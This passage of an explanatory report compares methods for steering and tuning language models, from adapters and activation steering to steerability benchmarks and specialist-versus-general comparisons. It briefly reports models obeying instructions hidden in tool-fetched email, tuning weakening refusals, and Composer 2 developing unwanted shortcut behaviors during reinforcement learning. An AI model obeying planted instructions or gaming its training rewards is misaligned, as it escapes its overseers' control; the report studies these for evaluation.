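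The training mattered, because the base model's answers barely changed when Lee and colleagues gave it the same percentages. A model trained on one pair of aims covered four to five times the base model's range on a different pair, with only the prompt changed, so it had apparently learned to act on stated percentages in general. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a current model might follow such a prompt far better without special training.

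A model can also learn to ignore the numbers and give everyone the same good answer. To prevent this, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) proposes training that favors answers that make it possible to tell which preference the model was given.

### Adapters trained together

Karouzos and Aletras put the preference into the model's parameters. Their method, LambdaMix, adds one LoRA adapter per aim to a frozen base model. In the notation used earlier for a single adapter, and leaving out a scaling constant, the output for two aims is

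output = xW + p₁xA₁B₁ + p₂xA₂B₂

LambdaMix resembles Rewarded Soups with adapters, except that it trains the adapters together. In each round, one preference vector sets both the adapter mixture that generates the answers and the weights on the rewards used to update the adapters. The adapters thus learn from answers they produced together. When Karouzos and Aletras varied only the mixture or only the reward weights during training, the range of helpfulness scores fell from 1.93 points to less than 0.14.

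On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix with equal weights scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, higher on both than any of the ten separately trained specialists. The specialist that the paper compares with it most directly scored 5.04 and 7.75. LambdaMix used one training run and 32,000 training answers, while each set of five specialists used five runs and 160,000 answers. The comparison slightly favors LambdaMix because it had two adapters, while each specialist had one of the same rank.

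Storage is a weak argument against separate specialists. Each one added about 6.6 million parameters, so 66 of them would add about 437 million, or about 5% of the base model. The training runs cost more than the storage.

On Olmo 3 7B, a method called HoE, which trains separate adapters and then a router to mix them, had a larger hypervolume than LambdaMix on both tasks that Karouzos and Aletras tried. Putting rewards on a common scale raised LambdaMix's hypervolume on all four models for helpfulness and harmlessness, on two of four for math problems with formatting rules, and on neither of two for rewriting comments to hide personal details. All these tests used two aims, so they don't show how well three or more adapters would mix.

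### Reward models that guide word choice

A provider can leave the language model untouched and adjust its choice of each token. This takes a special reward model that scores possible next tokens instead of finished answers. GenARM uses one for each aim and combines them as follows:

new probability ∝ base probability × (score₁)^(p₁/β) × (score₂)^(p₂/β) × …

The constant β sets how strongly the reward models affect the result, and the software rescales the products so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the next word in a discharge letter is either "stop" or "ask". The base model gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the caution model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the other reward models score both words equally and β is 1, the probability of "ask" rises from 0.4 to 0.57 with a caution weight of 0.5, and to 0.73 with a weight of 1.

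GenARM requires training and running a separate reward model for each aim. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) uses a single reward model that takes the whole preference vector as input. In its safety test, this raised hypervolume by 18.5% over PARM, the best earlier method, which also used one reward model but kept some separate parameters for each aim. A 7-billion-parameter reward model could guide a frozen 65-billion-parameter model, so the provider can avoid training the large model. However, the provider must run the reward model alongside the large one for every token. The method also needs the large model's token probabilities, which a customer who receives only finished text doesn't have.

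Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, object that combining aims into one weighted score can hide conflicts between them. They treat each aim as a party that offers the language model incentives to choose certain tokens. The aim's weight and reward limit how much it can offer, and each offer depends on the others. They prove that this process has a single stable outcome for the model's choices. The method needs no new training, but it relies on reward models that have already been trained, and the customer still has to supply the weights.

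### Activation steering

For activation steering, researchers look for a direction in a model's internal signals that corresponds to a trait such as caution, often by comparing the signals on contrasting examples. If h is the model's internal state at one layer and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the directions for three traits, the software replaces h with

h + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃

where each a sets the strength of one trait. The provider can change the strengths at any time without another training run.

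Earlier methods in effect used the preference weights as the steering strengths. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) instead converts the weights into strengths using a table of coefficients, so that a request for more caution can also adjust the strengths for candor and brevity. This helps because a direction for one trait may affect another.

Activation steering assumes that a model represents some traits roughly as straight lines. *FleetPilot* (2026) notes that this is an approximation, so even with a single direction, a stronger push won't necessarily produce more of the trait. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes how strong steering can also reduce a model's general ability. Activation steering needs the least training of all these methods, but the hospital would have to test what a caution setting of 0.6 does to its letters.

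## How accurately steering works

A steered model should do what the customer asked, to the degree the customer asked, and change nothing else. Changing the requested behavior too much or too little is miscalibration, and changing something the customer didn't mention is a side effect.

Suppose a doctor tells a model to make a discharge letter much easier to read. The draft is at an eleventh-grade reading level, and the doctor wants about a fifth-grade level in the same formal tone. The model returns a letter at an eighth-grade level that begins "Hey there". The reading level dropped only half as far as the doctor wanted, which is miscalibration. The casual tone is a side effect.

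Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure both errors. They score each attribute of a text from 0 to 1, so that each text is a point and each request is an arrow from the original text to the target. Suppose the doctor's draft scores 0.8 for reading difficulty and 0.7 for formality. The target is (0.2, 0.7), and the model's letter scores (0.5, 0.3).

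- The steering error is the straight-line distance from the result to the target, or √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- Miscalibration is the shortfall or overshoot along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change, or 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.
- The side-effect score, which they call orthogonality, is the movement at right angles to the request, divided by the total movement, or 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

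A perfect rewrite scores zero on all three. A side-effect score of about 0.71 means the text changed as much in unrequested ways as in the requested one.

### Rewriting text on request

Chang and colleagues took 64 texts from news stories, Reddit posts, novels and plot synopses, and made 32 requests about each. They used simple formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request named three of these attributes, with "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. The models included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 through GPT-4.1, the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, and small versions of DeepSeek-R1.

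The largest Llama model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had a median steering error of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for choosing results at random. Its median side-effect score was 0.72, so a typical rewrite changed the text about as much in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Size helped more with miscalibration, which fell from 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.46 for the 70-billion one. Some miscalibration was unavoidable because the model had to guess how much change "slightly" meant.

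Side effects were worst when a request went against the usual patterns of writing. Difficult texts are often formal, and when Llama 3.3 made a text harder to read, it tended to make it more formal too. Its steering error was 0.40 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.54 when it moved them in opposite directions, as a doctor's request for a formal letter in plain words would.

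The side-effect score probably overstates what a customer would notice. Each request named three attributes, and a rewrite that changed them in the wrong proportions counted as having a side effect even if it left the fourth attribute alone. The formality formula also only counts parts of speech, so a letter can score as less formal just because it uses more verbs and pronouns.

Better prompts reduced miscalibration, but side effects stayed severe under every prompt that Chang and colleagues tried. On the small Llama 3.1, miscalibration fell from 0.67 to 0.44 when the prompt gave concrete advice, such as "combine shorter sentences into longer ones", and didn't tell the model to leave everything else alone. Generating up to 128 rewrites and keeping the one nearest the target worked better, so the model could produce the right rewrite but rarely did so on the first try. Each doubling of the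 number of rewrites lowered the median error by at most 0.03.

### Evidence from newer models

There seems to be no published repeat of this test on 2026 models. The closest substitute measures unwanted changes but not their degree. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models make an edit and then reverse it. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original ledger, so any difference is an unwanted change.

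After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents scored 81% for similarity to the originals, compared with 73% for Claude 4.6 Opus and 72% for GPT-5.4. GPT-4.1, one of the models in the earlier study, scored 50%. Newer models are therefore much better at preserving what they weren't asked to change, and the 2025 figures probably understate their accuracy. Results also depended on the material, since 17 of the 19 models handled Python code without loss. Still, the best model of early 2026 lost about a fifth of the content in this task, where errors accumulate without being corrected.

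Even one-word instructions have side effects. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told three models, including GPT-5-mini, to adopt styles such as concise, friendly or polite. Qwen3-8B, one of the three, then compared the answers with neutral ones. It judged the concise answer more expert than the neutral one only 26% of the time. Part of this may be unavoidable, because a short answer has less room to display expertise.

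Asking for a second quality sometimes weakened the first. When Cho and colleagues asked Llama 3 only to be concise, its answers beat the neutral ones for concision 81% of the time and for expertise 28% of the time. When they asked it to be expert as well, its answers won on expertise 71% of the time but on concision only 48% of the time, so they were no longer more concise than the neutral ones. "Efficient" and "helpful" conflicted in the same way. In the other three pairs they tried, such as "curious" and "empathetic", the second request improved the second quality without weakening the first.

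A number might convey degree better than a word does. *DIAL* (2026) uses the example "Keep it short", which doesn't specify how short, and adds a small adapter that takes the desired strength of an instruction as a number. Higher settings produced steadily stronger personas across several model families. This shows that the settings are in the right order, but not which setting would produce a one-page letter.

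### Activation steering against prompting

Activation steering also offers a numerical control. The broadest comparison with prompting is *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The task was to work a given concept, from a set of up to 500, into answers to ordinary requests.

GPT-4o-mini scored how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. To assess side effects, Yang and colleagues averaged the changes in eleven measures, including fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. They also checked how well each method carried over to other languages and how much training data it needed.

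On both models, every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt also had worse side effects. A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, raised the concept score on the larger model by 1.30 points but worsened the eleven measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalized scale. Side effects generally grew as the steering got stronger. Providers can therefore use activation steering to push a concept further than a prompt can, if they accept worse side effects.

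The ranking depends on giving all eleven measures equal weight. Some activation methods did better than prompting on particular measures, so a bank that cared about only two or three of them might choose differently. Both models are small and date from 2024, and working a concept into an answer is a cruder task than making a letter 20% more cautious.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, reached a similar result on three small models and found that activation steering works less well for exact requirements than for general aims. They tested requests at three levels of detail, from a general aim such as enthusiasm to an exact requirement such as using the word "hooray". On Gemma 2, the best activation method scored 2.94 out of 4 for general aims, almost as high as prompting, but 1.72 for exact requirements. Two simpler methods scored below 0.1 for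 exact requirements, while prompting stayed at around 3. The hospital could perhaps use activation steering for a gentler tone, but it should put the list of approved drugs in the prompt.

### Predicting the side effects

A provider would like to know the side effects of steering a model before doing it. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured them for 67 behaviors, from concision to refusing harmful requests, in three open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered every behavior that responded reliably (47 to 52, depending on the model) and had a judge model score each answer on all 67 behaviors.

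Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a side effect, so steering one behavior changed 22 to 33 others on average. Most changes were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but the largest tenth exceeded 0.76 points on two of the models. Steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so measurement noise can't explain the effects.

Whatever its purpose, steering tended to make answers either longer and more elaborate or shorter and plainer, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. That fits what happened when Cho and colleagues asked for concise answers.

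Engineers often guess at side effects by checking whether two steering directions point the same way. This works badly, partly because side effects aren't symmetric. On one model, steering toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between the two directions is the same in both cases, so it can't predict both results.

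Ong and colleagues built a better forecast from about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary answers per model, without steering any of them. They first fitted a probe for each behavior, which estimates from the model's internal signals how strongly the behavior is present. They then fitted a map that predicts how a change at one layer will look a few layers later. If v is the steering direction, W the map and r the probe for another behavior, then

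forecast = (Wv) · r

A positive result means that steering should strengthen the other behavior, and a negative result means that it should weaken it.

Among the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Ong and colleagues call side effects "largely predictable", but that is generous for a method that gets the direction wrong in at least one in five of its strongest predictions. It was worse at ranking side effects by size and direction together, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 between the predicted and measured rankings, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 between repeated measurements. A provider could use the predictions to decide which side effects to test for first, but not as a substitute for testing.

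### Long conversations

A model that follows an instruction in its first reply may not keep following it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) gave seven recent models a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asked questions that invited longer answers. Between the third and twelfth turns, it checked whether the model answered the question and still obeyed the rule.

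Six of the models succeeded roughly 90% to 100% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 62% of the time. The average fell only from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12, so the choice of model mattered far more than the length of the conversation. In 89% of the failures, the model could still state the rule when asked, so a longer memory would not have fixed them. The test is small, with 125 checks per model, and GPT-5.4 was both one of the models tested and the main judge, though two other judges mostly agreed with it on a sample.

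Models drift out of character in much longer conversations. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned fictional characters to seven models from 2025 and kept each conversation going for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually reverted toward their default personality, and did so faster when the user wanted practical help, such as a recipe, than when the user asked the character about itself. Very few real conversations last that long, but a player might well talk to the studio's pirate captain for 100 rounds. The model would probably drift out of character sooner if it also had to explain the game's controls.

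### Conflicting instructions

The bank forbids investment advice in its system prompt, but some customers will ask for it anyway. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on more than 2,300 conflicts of this kind. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user's request 84.6% of the time. When the conflicting instruction was hidden in material a tool had fetched, such as an email, they followed the user's instructions only 69.6% of the time.

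The averages cover a wide range, from 97.8% for the best configuration to 32.9% for the worst. If one in a thousand of the bank's three million monthly messages challenged the rule, even the best configuration would break it about 66 times a month, assuming it failed at the same rate as in the test. Wording the rule more strictly helped some models but not others.

Some models barely prioritize one source of instructions over another. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that, of eight models, some favored the system prompt, some the user, and some neither. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 13% of conflicts over instructions such as format and style. In a test on four kinds of conflict, activation steering raised this to 53%. A company that plans to steer a small open-weight model with a system prompt should first check whether the model follows that prompt when a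 user contradicts it.

### Faults that fine-tuning shares

Tuning has side effects too. Yang and colleagues included two kinds of tuning in their comparison, and the table gives some of their results for the smaller Gemma model. Each figure is the change from the unmodified model on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in the requested concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
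| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning without an adapter | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| A-PSR, learned activation steering | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean, simple activation steering | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The adapter expressed the concept slightly more strongly than the better prompt, but its answers lost almost three times as much relevance. It clearly outperformed the fixed prompt, with a larger gain for the same loss of relevance. Whether tuning or prompting works better on this task therefore depends on how good the prompt is. The figures for tuning without an adapter are less reliable because they cover 13 concepts instead of 50.

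This test is hard for tuning because each adapter was trained on only 72 pairs of answers, and a model trained to bring up one concept everywhere will naturally stray from the question. But tuning has side effects in large, careful projects too. When Thomson Reuters trained its legal model, the model's legal scores rose while its scores for factuality and robustness fell. Tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

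Training can greatly reduce miscalibration. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, rewarding rewrites that came closer to the target for difficulty and formality. Average miscalibration fell from 0.99 to 0.29, while the side-effect score rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The side-effect comparison favors the untrained model, because it returned the text unchanged for 13% of the requests. The trained model still made some odd edits. When asked to make a news story less formal, it changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted" and added so much filler that the reading level rose from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6.

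That adapter made the model better at following requests for any degree of a behavior, whereas ordinary tuning builds one degree into the weights. If the hospital's tuned model is too cautious, the hospital has to change the examples and retrain it, or correct it with a prompt and accept the errors that come with prompting.

Tuning should have an advantage in long conversations. The models that played characters drifted back toward their defaults, but tuning changes the default itself, so a model tuned to play a pirate should drift less. This is an inference from how tuning works, and a direct test over 100 rounds would be stronger evidence. Tuning offers less protection against conflicting instructions, because a tuned model still reads its users' messages and whatever its tools fetch.

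## Whether tuned specialists still outperform general models

Tuning has side effects, as steering does, so a tuned model has to perform better to justify them. A fair test compares the tuned model with the best general model available, and gives the general model a good prompt and the same documents and tools. Few published comparisons do all of this. In many, the general model gets a short instruction while the specialist has trained on thousands of examples. Others come from companies that sell the specialist, or cover only the task it was trained for.

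Whether a tuned model outperforms a general one can depend on which general model it is compared with. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of coding in large software projects. Few tuned models beat the general models in their tests by as much as that 15.4-point gap.

### Two early results

In 2023, Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model for finance. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT's published scores with GPT-4's, using the same number of worked examples in the prompt. It also included small models that other researchers had trained for each task.

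| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the tone of news and posts about a company | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat the model built for the whole field on four of the five tasks, but small models built for a single task did better than GPT-4 on headlines and name-finding. These small models were very narrow; the name-finding model scored 83 after training on similar agreements but only 17 after training on general text.

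BloombergGPT is weak evidence about tuning today because Bloomberg trained it from scratch, whereas companies now start from open-weight models that already reason well. Li and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4 may have performed better because it was larger.

In *LoRA Land* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, 224 of 310 tuned models beat GPT-4 on the tasks they were tuned for. Each was one of ten small open models with an adapter trained on one of 31 tasks. GPT-4 beat even the best tuned model on six tasks. Its largest leads were in Python coding, 83% to 43%, and on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, 77% to 59%.

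The *LoRA Land* team worked at Predibase, whose business includes tuning models. They gave every model a simple prompt with at most one example, which favored the tuned models because they had already learned each data set's conventions. GPT-4, for example, scored 0.01 out of 1 at naming the topics of Reuters articles, probably because it worded the topics differently from the answer key. Prompts also mattered on a set of questions about financial reports, where GPT-4 tied with a tuned model at 69%, then reached 78% when Li and colleagues told it to reason step by step.

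### C3 AI's private programming language

C3 AI has one of the best cases for tuning because its Type System is private. The company's coding test has 97 tasks. In each, the model gets an empty function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the code, and C3 AI runs automatic tests on it.

In *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models*, Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues (2026) report that C3 AI's tuned model, Narwhal V11, passed 74% of the tasks, compared with about 60% for general models working as agents with tools. Narwhal has 27 billion parameters and answered in under a second, while the agents took two minutes. Its lead of about 13 tasks is probably not just luck, though the sample is small.

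C3 AI designed and ran the test itself. It gave the general models more help than most such tests do, with tools that supplied information about the company's programming interfaces, infrastructure and documentation. But Narwhal had also trained on the company's code. If the general models couldn't search that code, some of Narwhal's lead may come from that training, and a general model with better tools could close that part of the gap.

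The general models were GPT-5.4 at medium effort and Claude Opus 4.6. Neither was the best available at the time, as the article itself praises Opus 4.7, and several stronger models have come out since. The article also doesn't report whether Narwhal got worse at anything, such as ordinary Python.

A stronger general model could close the gap in accuracy more easily than the gap in speed. A programmer who wants suggestions while typing can't wait two minutes for each one. C3 AI says Narwhal has also improved with each stronger open-weight base model, without any other change to its pre-training recipe.

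### Cursor's Composer

To build a model that worked well inside its own code editor, Cursor continued pre-training Kimi K2.5 on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). During reinforcement learning, the model worked in a copy of the product, with the same tools for reading, searching and editing files.

The table gives Cursor's results on its own test, CursorBench, and on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software problems. The last column gives the scores that the general models' developers reported from runs with their own software.

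| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual, run by Cursor | SWE-bench Multilingual, developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | – |

Training added 25 points on CursorBench. On the public test, the gain was almost nine points when Cursor ran both models, but less than one point over the score that Kimi's developer reported. Much of what Composer learned may therefore be how to use Cursor's tools. It also seems to have gained some broader skill, because it scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, which is about 11 points above the developer's figure for Kimi.

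Cursor has good reasons for using its own test. CursorBench tasks come from its engineers' real sessions, so the requests are short and often vague, and the typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public tests. But Cursor also trained Composer in the software that runs the test, which could favor Composer, and GPT-5.4 still scored higher. Tuning did bring a much weaker model close to the best general ones, which is useful if the tuned model is cheaper to run.

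The next version, Composer 2.5, roughly matched two general models. On a harder CursorBench, it scored 63.2, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 61.6 and GPT-5.5 at 59.2 when both used their default effort. At higher effort, Opus 4.7 scored 64.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 64.3, according to Cursor's product page, *Composer*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third behind the same two models on several independent coding tests.

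Cursor has since announced that it was training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computation. In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). On November 30, Cursor's editor became Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The decision to train a larger model suggests that Cursor saw limits to how much it could gain by tuning Kimi, although access to SpaceXAI's computers may have been reason enough.

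### Fixed formats

Tuned models have their clearest leads where every answer must fit a fixed scheme. In relation extraction, for example, a model reads a passage and picks the relationship between two names from a list, such as employer and employee. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), a tuned Llama with 3 billion parameters scored 0.844 out of 1 across seven data sets, compared with 0.693 for GPT-5.4 and 0.662 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tuned Qwen with half a billion parameters scored 0.828. Unlike the general models, the tuned models had two worked examples in the prompt, but a further comparison with matched examples showed that the lead came from the training.

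Much of this advantage can come from learning the classification scheme rather than understanding the text. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) tested models on sorting documents into 51 subcategories. Compared with a well-prompted Qwen 3.5, tuning added 8.7 points for choosing the right broad category and 29.2 points for keeping to the subcategories. The tuned model beat leading general models by 15 to 20 points on the main test but by only 7.4 on real documents. *FinVector-Market-4B* (2026) argues that a credible study of tuning has to measure learning the scheme separately from understanding the text.

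Adding examples to the prompt doesn't always let a general model match a tuned one. In *LAMUS* (2026), a tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters reached 85.3% at classifying the parts of legal arguments in US court opinions, well above any prompted model in the test. Adding a fixed set of generic examples to the prompt didn't help, but the test data came from Texas criminal courts, so examples chosen for each case might have worked better.

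*Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) reports the test most like the bank's sorting. Huynh and Pham gave models posts from four mental-health forums on Reddit and asked which condition each post concerned, then repeated the test with the conditions' names deleted from the posts. The scores below are for recognizing anxiety. They combine the share of anxiety posts a model found with the share of its anxiety labels that were correct.

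| Model | Original posts | Condition names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 0.846 | Not tested |
| MentalBERT, an older kind of small model, tuned | 0.831 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, tuned | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompted | 0.806 | 0.720 |

The tuned Qwen beat one general model and lost to another, so a study that compared it with only one of the two would have reached a different conclusion. Luna also returned invalid labels for 15% of the original posts, and these labels counted as errors. Software that allows a model to output only valid labels would prevent this without training.

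Deleting the names reduced the tuned Qwen's performance most. About 69% of the anxiety posts contained "anxiety" or a related word, and Qwen had probably learned to rely on such words. If most of the bank's training messages about a death use the word "bereavement", its tuned model may likewise miss the widow who writes only that her husband died in March.

### Medicine, law and finance

Tuning helps less with questions that require professional knowledge and judgment. A specialist usually beats the model it was tuned from but loses to the best general one. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, including six medical models from other developers, on 30 medical task sets. On tasks with checkable answers, Google's MedGemma 27B had an average win rate of 0.502, against 0.461 for the general Gemma 3 27B and 0.663 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Google's leading general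 model in the test.

Specialists did better on open-ended medical questions. Baichuan M3, a medical version of Qwen3, scored 0.568, compared with 0.516 for Qwen3. It also beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 0.639.

The benefit of medical tuning seems to shrink as models get larger. At 4 billion parameters, MedGemma was better than Gemma at diagnosis in most specialties, but at 27 billion it had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology, according to *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026). A newer general model can also outperform medically tuned ones. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), two medical models scored about 17% and 20% higher than their base models, but an untuned Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters had the highest average score.

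Retrieval may not be a good substitute for tuning in very small models. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) found that the medically tuned MedGemma 4B scored 53.3%, 6.8 points higher than Gemma, while retrieved passages did not significantly improve either model's accuracy. The passages were explanations of exam questions, so a hospital's own records might help more.

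*MEDSYN* (2026) found an exception in heart and lung cases, where medical models averaged 64.1% and proprietary general models 60.0%. But the comparison covered eight specialties, and a four-point lead in one of them could be chance.

In law, whether a tuned model beat a general one depended on how broad the test was. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a version of Gemma 3 tuned on German law. It scored 76.4% on open questions about the civil code, beating GPT-5, but on a more varied set it scored 54.5% to GPT-5's 77.2%. GPT-5 was running at minimal reasoning effort, so it could probably have done better on both.

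*LegalOne* (2026) reports that its own legal model, with 8 billion parameters, performs about as well as much larger general models. The model showed no clear advantage in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge legal answers. General models did best on that test, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring nearly 87. Judging an answer takes different skills from writing one, so the two results are compatible.

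Results in finance are similar. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), finance-tuned models as a group predicted share-price reactions slightly better than general models over one of two time periods, with no reliable difference over the other. However, general Qwen models had all the top scores. *BizCompass* (2026) found that tuning substantially improved answers to multiple-choice finance questions but barely helped with complex tables. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that how well a tuned model detected errors in financial documents depended largely on its base model.

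### What tuned models forget

A model uses many of the same parameters for different kinds of work. When a hospital trains it on discharge letters, the training algorithm measures only errors in the letters, so it may change those parameters in ways that improve the letters but make the model worse at arithmetic or translation. Tests on the letters alone won't detect this loss, which is called forgetting.

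Tuning can also make models worse at following instructions. Warner and colleagues noticed that medically tuned models and small models were more likely to ignore the requested answer format. Their grading software was marking correct answers wrong, so they rewrote it to accept more formats. A hospital that feeds a model's answers into other software would have the same problem.

Tuning can even make a model worse in its own field. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version tuned for medicine. UltraMedical scored lower on both tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms. After examining the model's internal components, the researchers concluded that tuning had left the model's knowledge in place but made it rely too heavily on the components that respond to jargon.

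The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix general text into the training data. A change that damages an old skill then increases the measured error, so the training algorithm tends to avoid it. Lorica found that companies usually add general text when they continue pre-training. This reduces forgetting but doesn't always prevent it. Thomson Reuters added general text, and its model still lost some factuality and robustness.

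An adapter leaves the base model unchanged, so as another precaution, the hospital's server can apply the adapter only to discharge letters and use the original model for everything else. This doesn't help if writing the letters requires a skill that the adapter has damaged.

Ordinary tuning trains a model to reproduce an expert's text, even where the wording is very unlike its own. In Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, the MIT method in Thinking Machines Lab's chart of tool use, the model first writes its own answer. A copy of the model that is given the expert's example then rates each token of that answer, and training moves the model toward those ratings. Because the model trains on text close to what it would already write, its other abilities should change less. The chart measures only the new skill, so it doesn't show how much those other abilities declined.

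Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers. When C3 AI used it to improve Narwhal's answers to questions about the platform, the score on the separate coding test rose by 6 to 8 points. Both tests concern the same platform, however, so the gain doesn't rule out a decline in unrelated skills. The method can also produce unwanted behavior. During Composer 2's training, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or use only the terminal, and Cursor had to add rewards to correct such behavior.

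### Which tasks still favor tuning

Private knowledge is a good reason to tune a model when there is a lot of it and the model must use it fluently, as with C3 AI's programming language. The hospital's drug list fits in a prompt, so it isn't a good reason to tune. Stronger agents may soon match Narwhal's accuracy, and companies that can wait two minutes for an answer would then have little reason to train a model.

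The evidence that tuning improves accuracy is strongest for fixed formats, where even very small models benefit. The bank should still start with a general model, a full description of its categories, well-chosen examples and software that blocks invalid labels. If it then tunes a model, it should test that model on messages without the usual keywords.

Tuning can bring an open-weight model to about the level of the best proprietary models at using one product's tools. Tuning suits a company like Cursor, which has a large product and can build a realistic copy of it for training. A smaller company would probably do better to make its tools easier for a general model to use.

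The best general models usually outperform specialists at open-ended reasoning, so a hospital that wants help with a puzzling diagnosis would do better to rent one. None of these comparisons includes GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, which may have widened general models' lead. Specialists will improve when developers tune newer open-weight models, but the general models they have to catch up with are improving too.

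## What each arrangement costs

A tuned model can score higher than a general one and still not be worth the cost of preparing, testing and running it, and of repeating much of that work when the base model changes. The cost comparisons below use illustrative round figures of $100 an hour for staff time and $3 an hour to rent a graphics processor.

### Preparing a model

Computing is usually a small part of the cost of preparing an adapter. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*, Chudoba, Alyaev and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for four models with 0.8 to 2 billion parameters, using 700 examples per task. Training took an average of 76 to 196 minutes on one A100 processor, depending on the model, or about $4 to $10 at the assumed rental rate. Larger models need more memory, but Li and colleagues report that LoRA cut the memory needed to tune GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350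 gigabytes, and that a later variant can tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte processor.

Preparing the examples costs far more than training on them. If doctors spend ten minutes checking each of a thousand discharge letters, their time costs about $16,700, while Thinking Machines would charge $6.75 to train on those letters. Thomson Reuters' final training run was also a small part of its total, at $450,000 of a $40 million project. A prompt doesn't require collecting examples. If one person spends a week writing and adjusting it, the hospital pays $4,000.

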